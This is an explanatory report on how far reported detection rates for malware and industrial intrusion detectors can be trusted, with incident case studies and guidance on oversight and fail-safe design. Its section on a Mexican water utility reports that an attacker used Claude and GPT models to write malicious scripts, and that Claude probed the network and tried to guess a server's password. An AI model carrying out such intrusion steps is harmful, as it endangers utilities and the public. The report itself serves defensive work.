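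The review's scoring system doesn't require enough evidence to justify the word "consistently." Raza and colleagues rated each study from one to three for method, evidence and practical impact, and gave the top mark for evidence to strong tests on benchmark datasets. The scoring descriptions don't require newer test files, a realistic share of malware or data from endpoints. If many studies share the same flaw, such as shuffling old and new files together, their agreement is weak evidence of performance in the field. The review therefore gives more support to the claim that AI models do well on benchmarks than to the claim that they would make a plant safer.

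### What complete products add

Vendors can fairly reply that their products combine several kinds of detector and that they update them often. Kaya and colleagues make the same point with an example. If the static layers catch 95% of malware and the behavioural layer catches 80% of the rest, the product catches

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99

or 99%. With their measured endpoint rates instead of 80%, and the same assumed 95%, the total would be about 97.5% or 95.9%. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the product would miss ten in the original example, about 26 with the endpoint-trained model and about 42 with the sandbox-trained one. A weak last layer still helps, but the files it misses are those that every other layer has also missed.

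Independent tests offer some support for the vendors' claims. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that standard evaluations of commercial products, such as those by AV-Comparatives, routinely report detection of more than 99% of the samples in a standard collection, with very few false alarms. These evaluations cover whole products, which the research studies rarely do. However, a standard collection may contain less of the difficult malware that causes real infections. The endpoint data can't confirm or refute these detection rates, because they include only programs that passed the earlier layers and don't show how many those layers stopped.

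EMBER2024's challenge set is indirect evidence that updates help products detect malware they missed at first, since at least five products detected each of its files after a month or more. But the set includes only files that were eventually detected, so it can't be used to estimate how often products never detect a file. A scan on VirusTotal may also lack the behavioural checks that the same product would run on a customer's computer, and those checks might have caught some of the files on the first day.

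The water plant could measure a product's false positive rate itself by running the detector for a trial period without letting it block anything, and counting the false alarms on its own software. If 3,000 varied, harmless files caused none, the staff could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. At 300 files a week, the trial would take ten weeks. They couldn't measure the detection rate this way, because if only one file in 10,000 were malicious, they would probably see no malware during the trial.

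## How far can reported detection rates for industrial plants be believed?

The water plant could run an anomaly detector silently for a few weeks and count the false alarms, as it could with a malware detector, but to measure the detection rate it would have to attack its own pumps. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021) notes that attacks on a working plant can damage it, and that companies are reluctant to share recordings that might expose trade secrets or weaknesses. Researchers therefore build small plants or simulations, attack those, and share the recordings.

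A detection rate from such a recording may be accurate for that recording, but it is a weak guide to performance at another plant, against a new type of attack or in the following month. Some common scoring methods also inflate the rate.

### Eleven days at one small plant

Many of the best-known results are based on a single recording from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), the research plant used in several of the earlier experiments. SWaT is a scaled-down treatment works with six stages, from water intake to disposal, each with its own PLC. The plant ran normally for seven days. Over the next four days, researchers carried out 36 attacks, such as shutting down a pump, from a position between the PLCs and the supervisory system. The recording contains second-by-second readings from more than 50 sensors and actuators, with the attacks labelled.

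SWaT is popular partly because it has real water, pumps and chemicals, which a simulation lacks. Its seven days of normal operation also suit detectors that learn only normal behaviour. Because the data are public, anyone can test a new method on the attacks that earlier researchers used.

However, seven days is too short to include a change of season or much wear on the pumps. Thirty-six attacks are also too few to measure a detection rate precisely. A detector that found 29 of them would have a rate of 81%, but even if the attacks were a random sample of what a plant might face, the true rate could be from about 65% to 90%. The researchers also ran each attack only once, so the data can't show whether a detector would find the same attack again under different conditions.

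The attacks also differ greatly in length. The counts in *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) imply about 15 hours of attacks in total, and a single attack lasts ten of those hours. A detector that flagged all of this attack and missed the other 35 would have a detection rate of about two thirds by time, but only 3% by number of attacks.

### 609 papers and 186 metrics

*SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers published up to 2021 that each proposed a method for detecting intrusions in industrial systems. Only a third used any public dataset. The rest relied on private data, so outsiders can't repeat their tests. The SWaT dataset and a recording from a miniature gas pipeline together appear in 20.4% of the 609 papers, or about three fifths of those that used public data.

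These two favourites have little in common:

| | SWaT | Gas pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Six stages of water treatment | One pump, one valve and one pressure sensor |
| Data | Readings of more than 50 devices every second | 274,628 network messages |
| Attacks | 36, each carried out once, some for hours | 35 types, repeated many times |
| Labels | Periods of time | Individual messages |
| Separate normal period | Seven days | None |
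| Share of the 609 papers | 9.0% | 11.8% |

A detection rate of 95% on the pipeline means the detector recognised 95% of the malicious messages. The same figure on SWaT usually means it flagged 95% of the seconds under attack, which may include hours when nothing new happened. The end of an attack on SWaT is also hard to define. Lamberts and colleagues report that the process can take some time to settle after an attack, so an alarm in that period may be reasonable but still count as a false alarm.

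Few researchers check whether a method works on more than one dataset. Of the 609 papers, 509 used only one, although Lamberts and colleagues found 35 public datasets. When papers did combine public datasets, these mostly came from the same laboratory. The network research also concentrates on Modbus, an industrial protocol with a market share of about 10%, so few results apply directly to plants that use other protocols.

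The choice of metrics creates a further difficulty. Lamberts and colleagues counted 186 metrics, including minor variants, and 157 papers that reported no numerical measure of detection. The most common metrics were accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Of the 354 papers that gave at least one of these, only 82 gave all four. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall included no figure that depends on harmless data, so readers can't rule out that the detector raised alarms most of the time.

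An F1 score alone isn't enough either. Suppose attacks make up 12% of a recording, as they do in SWaT. One detector flags all of the attack time, but a third of its flags are false. Another flags two thirds of the attack time and never raises a false alarm. Both have an F1 score of 0.80. On a day with no attack, the first would wrongly flag about 5,900 seconds and the second none.

The review ends in 2021, and one person extracted the data from the papers, so the exact percentages may be slightly off or out of date. Practice was already improving in one respect, with public datasets making up 54.7% of those in use by 2021.

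### Point adjustment

Researchers can also change the score after the detector has finished. Under a rule called point adjustment, they count every second of an attack as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any moment during it. If a detector flags only one second of a 600-second attack, the adjustment raises its recall from 0.17% to 100%.

The rule is sensible in principle, because an operator needs only one alarm to start an investigation. But it rewards correct alarms far more than it penalizes false ones. A lucky alarm during an attack earns 600 seconds of credit, while a false alarm counts as only one second of error.

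A detector that ignores the data and raises alarms at random can therefore score very well. If it flags each second with probability *q*, the chance that it flags at least one second of a 600-second attack is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁶⁰⁰

With *q* at 1%, this is 99.8%. The table shows the effect on F1 if every attack lasts 600 seconds and attacks take up 12% of the recording.

| Share of seconds flagged at random | Recall after adjustment | F1 before adjustment | F1 after adjustment |
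|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45% | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.85 |

Siwon Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that random scores looked as good as leading detectors after point adjustment. A high adjusted score, even an F1 of 0.96, therefore isn't evidence that a detector has learned anything. Some of the detectors that owe their reputation to such scores may still be good, but readers can't tell which without the unadjusted results.

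Studies can credit early warnings better by reporting the number of attacks found, the delay before the first alarm, and the number of false alarms per day. Without the delay, an alarm in the last second of an attack counts as much as one in the first. Only 48 of the 609 papers in Lamberts and colleagues' review reported a delay, and 16 used one of the newer metrics that take time into account.

### Attacks that are missing from the training data

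Point adjustment does not affect classifiers that judge one network message at a time, but their scores have a different weakness. Researchers usually train these classifiers on both normal and malicious messages. If they shuffle the messages before splitting them into training and test sets, both sets contain the same types of attack, so the scores don't measure how well the classifier detects a new type, which a real attacker may use.

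Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested this on the gas-pipeline data in *A False Sense of Security?*, using a random forest, a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between classes) and a neural network that takes account of message order. They left out one of the seven attack categories at a time from the training data and measured how many of the omitted category's messages each classifier still recognised.

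| Category removed from training | Classifier | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that change control parameters | Random forest | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Commands that change the state of a device | Neural network | 90.3% | 6.3% |
| Scans for devices and their functions | Support vector machine | about 98% | 28.4% |
| Commands with abnormal function codes | Random forest | almost 100% | 100% |

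The last row shows that a classifier can sometimes recognise an attack it has never seen. A function code specifies the action a Modbus device should perform, and these attacks used codes that never occur in normal traffic. Some of the scans in the training data also used such codes, so the random forest had already learned to associate them with attacks. Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers mostly learned signatures of particular attacks and recognised new attacks only when they resembled known ones.

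Even attacks in the same category could be too different for a classifier trained on some to reliably detect the others. Two attacks sent random pressure values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, far outside anything the pipeline could produce. A third sent believable values such as 7.52. When Kus and colleagues left the third attack out of the training data, all three classifiers detected far fewer of its messages. They reliably detected the impossible values, but a simple range check could do that too.

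Precision hardly changed in these tests, and the largest drop was 1.6 percentage points, for the neural network. A researcher who looked only at precision would therefore not notice that a classifier had missed almost every message of a new type.

These results come from one very small system and three classifiers. Kus and colleagues wanted to include more methods, but they couldn't get the programs for four recent ones from their developers or reproduce the published results themselves. The exact figures probably wouldn't hold elsewhere. The general problem is more certain because it follows from how classifiers learn from examples.

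*Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to test how well detection works when training includes every type of attack but fewer malicious messages. The random forest detected 98.7% of attacks when trained on all 48,049 malicious messages, but about 44% when trained on 5,000. A plant is unlikely to have even 5,000 labelled attack messages from its own network.

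The number of examples needed varied with the attack. Three were enough for an attack with an abnormal function code, while detection of false sensor readings kept improving as Wolsing and colleagues added more. They take this as a sign that the classifiers memorised individual attacks. That is plausible, but part of the fall to 44% may have occurred because attacks became much rarer in the training data, where the number of normal messages was left unchanged. This tends to make a classifier less likely to raise an alarm, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost detections.

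### Detectors that learn only from normal data

Detectors that learn only normal behaviour can flag attacks that don't resemble earlier ones, but harmless changes in the plant can also trigger alarms. Kus and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors of this kind found fewer attacks and raised more false alarms than classifiers trained on both normal behaviour and attacks.

These detectors may still depend on attack data indirectly, if researchers use it to choose settings such as the threshold. Wolsing and colleagues tried up to 10,000 combinations of settings for each of four detectors. On SWaT, a detector called TABOR had an F1 score of 0.79 with the best combination, but its median was 0.15. MinMax, a much simpler detector, learns the lowest and highest normal value of each sensor and allows some margin. Its median was 0.80 and its best score was 0.82.

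A researcher with labelled attacks can search for the best settings, but a plant without them has to guess. When Wolsing and colleagues applied the ten best combinations of settings for one dataset to another, those combinations did no better on average than randomly chosen ones. For a plant, MinMax's steady score is more useful than TABOR's best one. MinMax is a simple rule, so its score of 0.80 also suggests that much of the attack time in SWaT is easy to detect.

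Even a carefully chosen threshold can stop working within days. Shi and colleagues examined five detectors on SWaT. They calculated a common anomaly score for each one and set the threshold so that 1% of the normal training data would exceed it. When they applied the threshold to the normal periods during the four days of attacks, four of the detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of that time. The fifth, GeCo, which automatically derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. They don't identify the cause of the shift, but after learning from a week of normal operation, four of the detectors would have been useless the following week without adjustment.

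### How many false alarms is 0.1%?

Malware detectors check a file when it arrives, but anomaly detectors check the plant continuously, so a small false positive rate can produce many false alarms. For example, a detector that makes a decision every second makes 86,400 decisions a day. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises about 86 false alarms a day.

| Time between decisions | Decisions per day | False flags at 0.1% | False flags at 1% |
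|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 86 | 864 |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 | 29 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 1.4 | 14 |

If each flag took 20 minutes to investigate, three would take an hour, but 86 would take almost 29 hours, more than one person could do in a day. Because false alarms tend to cluster, staff can often treat several as one, so the table gives a rough upper estimate of the workload. It still shows why a false positive rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the detector makes a decision.

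An operator who sets the threshold to limit false alarms also needs the false positive rate to stay close to its target. In a test on HAI, another industrial dataset, Shi and colleagues set thresholds on normal data to give a false positive rate of 0.5%. On later data, one scoring method had a false positive rate of 0.51% and detected 38% of the attack time. Another detected 72%, but its false positive rate rose to 2.19%, more than four times the target.

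### The same disturbances on a simulator and a real plant

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested whether detection rates from a simulator carry over to a real facility. The simulator was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public model of a chemical plant with 53 data channels. The facility was a test loop for sodium cooling equipment with 143 channels.

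Hartung and colleagues reported earlier in 2026 that 30 detection methods scored far lower on real pilot plants than the scores commonly published for this simulator. However, each plant in their study had its own faults, so the scores may have been lower because the faults were harder to detect, rather than because of the plant data. Blakely therefore added the same disturbances to recordings of normal operation from both systems.

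Each disturbance imitates a kind of cyberattack and identifies instruments by their role. For example, one disturbance makes a flow reading oscillate. It requires that flow reading, a pressure reading that should respond and a pump signal that should not. A separate list matches these roles to the instruments in each system. Seven of the nine disturbances could run on both systems, and the other two needed equipment that the simulator lacks.

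Blakely scaled the disturbances to each instrument's range. The program draws a value

*x* = lower limit + width of the range × *b*

where *b* is a random number between 0 and 1. Its distribution depends on the severity. At the lowest of four levels, the values vary as much as the instrument's normal readings do. At the second, their standard deviation is a sixth of the range. The third level favours values near the limits, and the fourth can go past them. If a tank level normally averaged 65 cm in a permitted range of 50 to 80 cm, the second level would draw values that typically lie within 5 cm of 65 and never leave the range. An ordinary high-level or low-level alarm can't detect them, so Blakely concentrated on this level.

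The comparison covered eleven detectors from four families. Classical detectors use established statistics such as principal component analysis. Neural detectors reconstruct or predict readings. Dependency detectors learn which readings normally move together, and causal detectors try to learn which readings influence others. All ran on a 30-second grid with a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds. Blakely chose this limit before seeing any results.

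The table gives the detection rate of the best detector in each family, first on the simulator and then on the real plant. The rate is the share of disturbed moments that the detector flagged.

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 100% → 6% | 34% → 1% | 84% → 0% | 100% → 4% |
| Small, believable operator changes | 100% → 100% | 1% → 12% | 1% → 2% | 100% → 65% |
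| Unstable control loop | 100% → 100% | 90% → 1% | 95% → 2% | 100% → 100% |
| Changes that respect the physics | 100% → 100% | 41% → 2% | 100% → 2% | 83% → 9% |
| Growing sensor noise | 100% → 100% | 79% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 7% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% → 100% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 17% |

The neural detectors lost most of their performance on the real plant, except against the operator changes, which they had barely detected on the simulator. The classical detectors kept theirs except against an oscillating flow, where their detection rate fell from 100% on the simulator to 6% on the plant. An engineer could not have foreseen that drop from the simulator results. No detector could find replayed readings within the budget on either system.

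The classical results are less impressive than they look, because the table gives the result from the best of four detectors for each disturbance. A plant doesn't know which attack is coming, so it would have to run several detectors. If it ran all four and their false alarms never coincided, it could have nearly 12 a day instead of three.

Running only one detector would leave gaps. Blakely's change-point detector measures how quickly readings change. It couldn't distinguish a constant offset from normal operation, because adding the same amount to every reading leaves the differences between them unchanged. It also rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, since a healthy sensor always shows some noise. A detector based on principal component analysis, which responds to the readings' levels, perfectly separated the frozen sensors from normal data. A plant that wants a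 small set of detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things.

The detectors' ranking carried over better than their detection rates. At the 0.1% budget, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.65, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. About ten of the 45 pairs of detectors (22%) were still in opposite order. Blakely describes the association as positive but doesn't claim that it is statistically significant. For example, when the calculation included only the second severity level, randomly shuffling the detectors produced an equally strong agreement about 16% of the time.

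The rankings agreed more between the two systems than between two disturbances on the same system. For a buyer, it may therefore matter more that a test used the attacks they are concerned about than that it used a plant similar to theirs. Two systems and seven disturbances give only tentative support for this.

Point adjustment exaggerates a detector's usefulness, but counting flagged moments can understate it, because a detector that flags only a small share of them may still reveal the attack. The best neural detector flagged 10% of the moments disturbed by sensor drift. With 120 decisions an hour, an hour-long attack would produce about 12 flags if they were spread evenly, compared with an average of 0.12 false flags in a normal hour. An operator would probably notice. If the detector flagged only 1% of the disturbed moments, the attack would produce about one flag, which would be hard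 to distinguish from a false alarm.

The experiment can't show that simulation itself caused the difference. A chemical process and a sodium loop differ in many ways, and two simulators might disagree as much. Other choices could favour either result:

- About 96% of the segments in the plant recording showed steady operation, and none showed a startup or shutdown. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better in a plant that often changes state.
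- Blakely used one configuration per detector on both systems. A detector might improve with settings chosen for the plant.
- The test period was part of the training period, so the detectors never had to cope with drift like that in SWaT.
- The disturbances didn't adapt to the detectors. An attacker who knew the detector could do better.

Even so, the experiment provides evidence that most tests lack. It applies the same disturbances to both systems and measures the false alarms that come with the detection rates.

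### Finding the part that fails

An engineer can't tell from a poor detection rate what to repair. The detector's model of normal operation may be outdated, attacks may barely change its residuals, or its threshold may be wrong. Shi and colleagues propose checking these possibilities in that order.

They start with the reference, a record of the average and spread of the residuals in normal operation. For a single sensor, they score a residual *r* as

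*e* = ½ × ((*r* − *μ*) / *σ*)²

where *μ* is the normal average and *σ* the normal standard deviation. If the tank's residual is normally 0.3 cm with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, a residual of 0.9 cm scores 4.5. The average score in normal operation is 0.5, so this is nine times the usual value. For several sensors, the formula also accounts for how their residuals normally vary together.

Shi and colleagues divide each hour's median score by the expected average, then take the median of these hourly ratios. They keep the reference if the result is below 3 and investigate an update if it is above 10. On SWaT, GeCo's result was 0.18, while the results for the other four detectors ranged from 62.5 to about 8,700.

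The next two checks show that detectors with nearly identical symptoms can need different fixes. The table gives the share of attack time detected on SWaT, followed by the false positive rate. The moving threshold depends on recent scores, and the last column shows results for this threshold combined with an updated reference.

| Detector | Original threshold | Moving threshold | Updated reference and moving threshold |
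|---|---|---|---|
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10.4% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1% / 2.2% | 7% / 2.1% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5% / 1.2% |

NSIBF mainly needed a better threshold. GDN and FuSAGNet needed both a better threshold and a new reference. Neither change fixed TranAD, whose scores were no higher during attacks than at other times. An engineer would have to change its model or how it calculates scores. GeCo worked best without any change.

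None of these detectors would suit a plant that can tolerate only a few false alarms. Even with a false positive rate of 1.3%, a detector that made a decision every ten seconds would raise about 112 false alarms a day.

Updating the reference can also contaminate it with attack data, as happened with the ten-hour attack on SWaT. Shi and colleagues tried pausing for up to 24 updates in a row when alarms were unusually frequent. The pause helped FuSAGNet but not TranAD, and an attacker who stayed below the alarm threshold wouldn't trigger it.

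Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, Shi and colleagues found that updating only where the first check recommended it worked better than always or never updating. On average, a random moment under attack scored higher than a random normal one 81% of the time with selective updates, 76% with constant updates and 75% with none. However, they made the recommendations after seeing each whole recording, which an operator can't do. The rule also transferred badly to a plant that works in short batches, where only five of 17 recommended updates improved detection.

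The water plant could run the first check on its own data, since that check requires no attack labels. The plant would need recordings of attacks on its own equipment to find out whether the residuals respond to attacks, or how many attacks a new threshold would miss.

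## What does dependable operation require besides detection?

An alarm prevents harm only if someone notices it, finds the cause and acts in time. A plant therefore needs

time to detect + time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until harm

Suppose an attacker keeps the water plant's inlet valve open, so the tank will overflow in 50 minutes. The anomaly detector raises an alarm after 5 minutes, and an operator sees it 5 minutes later. Finding the cause takes 30 minutes, and a technician needs another 20 to reach the valve and close it. The valve is closed after 60 minutes, too late to prevent the overflow. An immediate alarm would reduce this to 55 minutes, and the tank would still overflow. Keeping the original detector but halving the diagnosis time would prevent the overflow with 5 minutes to spare.

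### From an alarm to its cause

Diagnosis is also a problem in real plants. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners to find out why plants rarely use AI-based detectors. The practitioners often struggled with the work that follows detection, such as diagnosing alarms. Limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology were among the barriers to adopting AI. Eighteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that a better detection rate alone wouldn't persuade many operators to adopt these detectors.

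Attribution methods are meant to help with diagnosis. They score each sensor and actuator by how much it contributed to an alarm. The simplest method ranks them by their residuals. Others, such as SHAP, change the inputs slightly and observe how the model's output responds, or calculate that response from the model's gradients.

The largest residual can point to the wrong device. In the earlier example, the tank gains 50 litres per second and loses 30, so the level rises by 1.2 cm a minute. If an attacker reports the open inlet valve as shut, the model predicts that the level will fall by 1.8 cm a minute. After one minute, the correctly working level sensor has a residual of 3 cm. The valve signal soon has none, because the model predicts that a valve reported shut a moment ago will stay shut. An operator who follows the residual ranking will inspect the level sensor.

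Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested eight attribution methods with five anomaly detectors. They used 47 attacks recorded at two water research plants in Singapore, one of them SWaT, and anomalies from a simulated chemical plant, which together gave them 156 manipulations to attribute. Residual rankings did poorly on this larger set, although earlier studies had reported good results from them. One of those studies had tested ten attacks and another only two.

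The more complex attribution methods did better, but only when they analysed readings from the start of the anomaly. In practice, they must use the readings at the time of the alarm. The detectors often raised alarms either immediately or long after an attack began, and the attributions were inaccurate at both points, probably because too little had changed at first and the effects had later spread to other sensors. Small manipulations of actuators with fixed states, such as open or shut, were the hardest to attribute.

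Combining several methods worked better than any single one. Fung and colleagues also see potential for attribution in work that doesn't have to happen in real time, such as investigating an incident afterward.

Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes a more successful system from the University of Bristol, which detected and identified all but one of 41 anomalies in SWaT data. Like other results on that recording, this one may not carry over to another plant. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) goes further by using large language models to write explanations with suggested checks for the operator. It relies on a qualitative analysis to show that the explanations are useful, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether they help operators find the cause faster.

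Even an unreliable explanation can save time on average. If checking the suggested device takes 10 minutes and a full search takes 30, following the suggestion first takes

10 + (1 − *q*) × 30 minutes

on average, where *q* is the probability that the suggestion is right. This is faster than an immediate full search if *q* is above one third. But a wrong suggestion extends the diagnosis to 40 minutes, which could cause an overflow that the staff would otherwise have prevented. CISA advises plants to train staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

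### Who may act on the alarm

At the water plant, the control-room operator may see an alarm about the tank while a security analyst in another building sees one about network traffic. It is possible that neither has the authority to disconnect the engineering workstation. CISA recommends defining such responsibilities in advance and showing the AI's performance on the operators' existing screens. It also recommends logging an AI system's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's.

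One sensible rule would let junior staff take steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. Any operator could compare the tank level with a gauge, even before anyone knew the cause of the alarm. A shift supervisor could block new commands from the workstation or switch the pumps to manual control. Only the supervisor or the independent safety system could stop the process, because stopping it on a false alarm would cut off the town's water.

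### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to destroy data and equipment at a large heat and power plant and at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, shows how much the outcome depended on the kind of machine.

At the heat and power plant, the attackers distributed a wiper, malware that destroys data. The antivirus software missed the file, but endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors what programs do on a computer, stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines after it had started to run. The EDR software used a simple check that needs no machine learning: an alarm is triggered when a program begins to change decoys called canary files.

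The EDR software had also detected a likely password theft during a period of suspicious activity between March and July. CERT Polska doesn't report how the plant responded to that alarm, and it couldn't confirm that the same attackers were responsible. If they were, a successful investigation could have removed them long before December.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged equipment that office security products seldom cover:

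| Equipment | Damage | Endpoint protection mentioned by CERT Polska |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at the large heat and power plant | Wiper began to overwrite files | Yes, EDR stopped it |
| Operators' display computers at some farms | The same wiper destroyed data | None |
| Controllers that link the farms to the grid operator | Attackers corrupted or deleted their software | None |
| Protection relays, in two cases | Attackers deleted essential files | None |
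| Devices that connect serial equipment to the network | Attackers reset them and locked out the staff | None |

CERT Polska doesn't say that the farms had no endpoint protection, so its absence is an inference. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely. Many of the devices still had default passwords. The attackers failed to break into the display computers whose administrator password had been changed, so the new password protected these computers as effectively as the EDR software protected the ones at the plant.

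A smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, was attacked on the same day. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers got in from a wind farm through a private mobile data network that both sites used. They then stopped several PLCs, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment.

The staff noticed the failure quickly, but because maintenance was under way, they wrongly assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. They began restoring the PLCs from backups at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10 and could have stopped the PLCs again. Customers never lost heat. Resetting the PLCs shortened the outage but erased logs that investigators needed.

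A network anomaly detector might have given a warning, since the attackers had scanned the plant's network eight days earlier. The plant reported the failure only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. CERT Polska now urges operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, has more limited reporting requirements.

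Good backups made this recovery unusually fast. In its 2025 survey, SANS, a security training organisation, found that industrial sites were detecting and containing incidents faster than ever but were still slow to restore operations fully.

### The CrowdStrike update

A security product can also cause an outage by itself. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its EDR software for Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. In its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike explained that the update relied on 21 input values while the software supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing value, and the whole computer crashed with it because the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

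CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing before they could receive the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. A customer couldn't have foreseen the crashes from the product's detection rate or false positive rate, because neither a false alarm nor an error in a machine learning model caused them.

CrowdStrike had sent the update to all customers at once. Customers could delay new versions of the software, but not this type of update. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control.

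If the water plant had used this product, its PLCs would have kept the pumps running, but the operators' screens and the engineering workstation could have crashed together. A spare display computer with the same software would have crashed too. The plant could reduce this risk by updating the spare a day after the other computers, but the spare would lack the latest protection for that day.

### The attempt on a Mexican water utility

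The attackers in Poland knew how to disable industrial equipment, but *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an attacker who showed no meaningful knowledge of it. In January 2026, the unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

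The attacker had asked Claude to explore the office network in general. Claude identified a server that connected the office network to industrial systems as a valuable target and tried to guess its password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational technology network.

Dragos found no new attack techniques and no new capabilities against industrial systems. The AI tools reduced days or weeks of programming to hours and supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked. They weren't always necessary, since Cybersecurity Dive reports that the same campaign compromised several other organisations by manual methods.

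This affects the threat models in earlier sections, many of which depend on what an attacker knows and can afford. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, is worth *V* to the attacker and costs *c*, it pays when

*pV* > *c*

If an attack costs a tenth as much, targets worth a tenth as much become attractive, even if attacks succeed no more often. A small utility therefore shouldn't assume it is too unimportant to attack, or that an intruder in its office network won't recognise the way into its OT.

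It is less clear whether AI can supply the process knowledge needed to cause physical harm. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that researchers at Kaspersky, a security company, think a lack of this knowledge has limited most attackers so far. Finding the server that leads to a plant's controls is much easier than working out which valve to open and how to hide the change from the operators. One failed attempt can't show how long this barrier will last, and more capable models have appeared since.

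Dragos recommends basic measures, such as strong authentication and separate networks, and also recommends monitoring OT networks. It sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in recommending it. The Polish attacks support both recommendations, since default passwords let the attackers in and an alarm could have exposed them earlier.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published their guidance on AI in OT on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

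1. **Understand AI.** Operators should know how AI can fail, train their staff and agree with vendors on who is responsible for what.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** They should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should protect the plant's data and require vendors to disclose AI features and let operators disable them.
3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** They should assign responsibilities and test a system away from the live plant before they test it in production.
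4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices into AI and AI-enabled OT systems.** They should monitor the AI's inputs and outputs, keep people involved in critical decisions and plan for the AI's failure.

The guidance warns that a model can drift, becoming less accurate when the production process changes. It recommends monitoring the model, defining thresholds for safe behaviour and updating the model with new plant data. But each update carries risks, because a few attack records in the training data can ruin some detectors, as Ozbek and colleagues showed, and a retrained model may no longer behave as it did in its safety tests. The water plant should therefore treat retraining like any other change to its controls, testing the new model and keeping a way to restore the old one.

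According to the guidance, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," which is the part of physical safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. To exercise this responsibility, people need enough time and information to overrule the AI. CISA calls for operators to understand when a system's results are unreliable and how many false alarms it raises compared with real events. CISA also says it is unclear whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for OT.

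For fail-safe design, CISA tells operators to plan how they would bypass or replace an AI system, and to set thresholds for returning to conventional control. At the water plant, the PLC could switch to a fixed chlorine dose if the camera's estimate differed too much from the reading on a conventional turbidity meter. Staff would need to practice running the plant this way regularly.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves most numbers to operators. Its example about predicting generator failures sets a target of 25% less downtime but requires only that false alarms be "rare". This flexibility is reasonable for advice that covers every sector, but it means two plants could both follow the guidance and accept very different risks.

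### Safety that doesn't depend on the AI

Engineers can limit the harm from a wrong AI command without making the AI more accurate. Suppose a chlorine dose between 0.8 and 1.5 milligrams per litre is always safe at the water plant. The PLC can then apply

dose = min(1.5, max(0.8, the AI's dose))

If the model outputs a dose of 9 milligrams, whether because of a dirty lens or an attack, the PLC delivers 1.5. A second rule could limit how fast the dose changes, which would give operators more time to notice an error. This protection works whatever input the model receives, but not against an attacker who can reprogram the PLC. It also fails if a flood makes 0.8 milligrams too little.

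The independent safety system is the next barrier. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by how often they may fail when needed. For functions that are rarely needed, the lowest grade, safety integrity level (SIL) 1, allows between one failure in every 100 times the function is needed and one in every 10. Each higher level lowers both limits tenfold.

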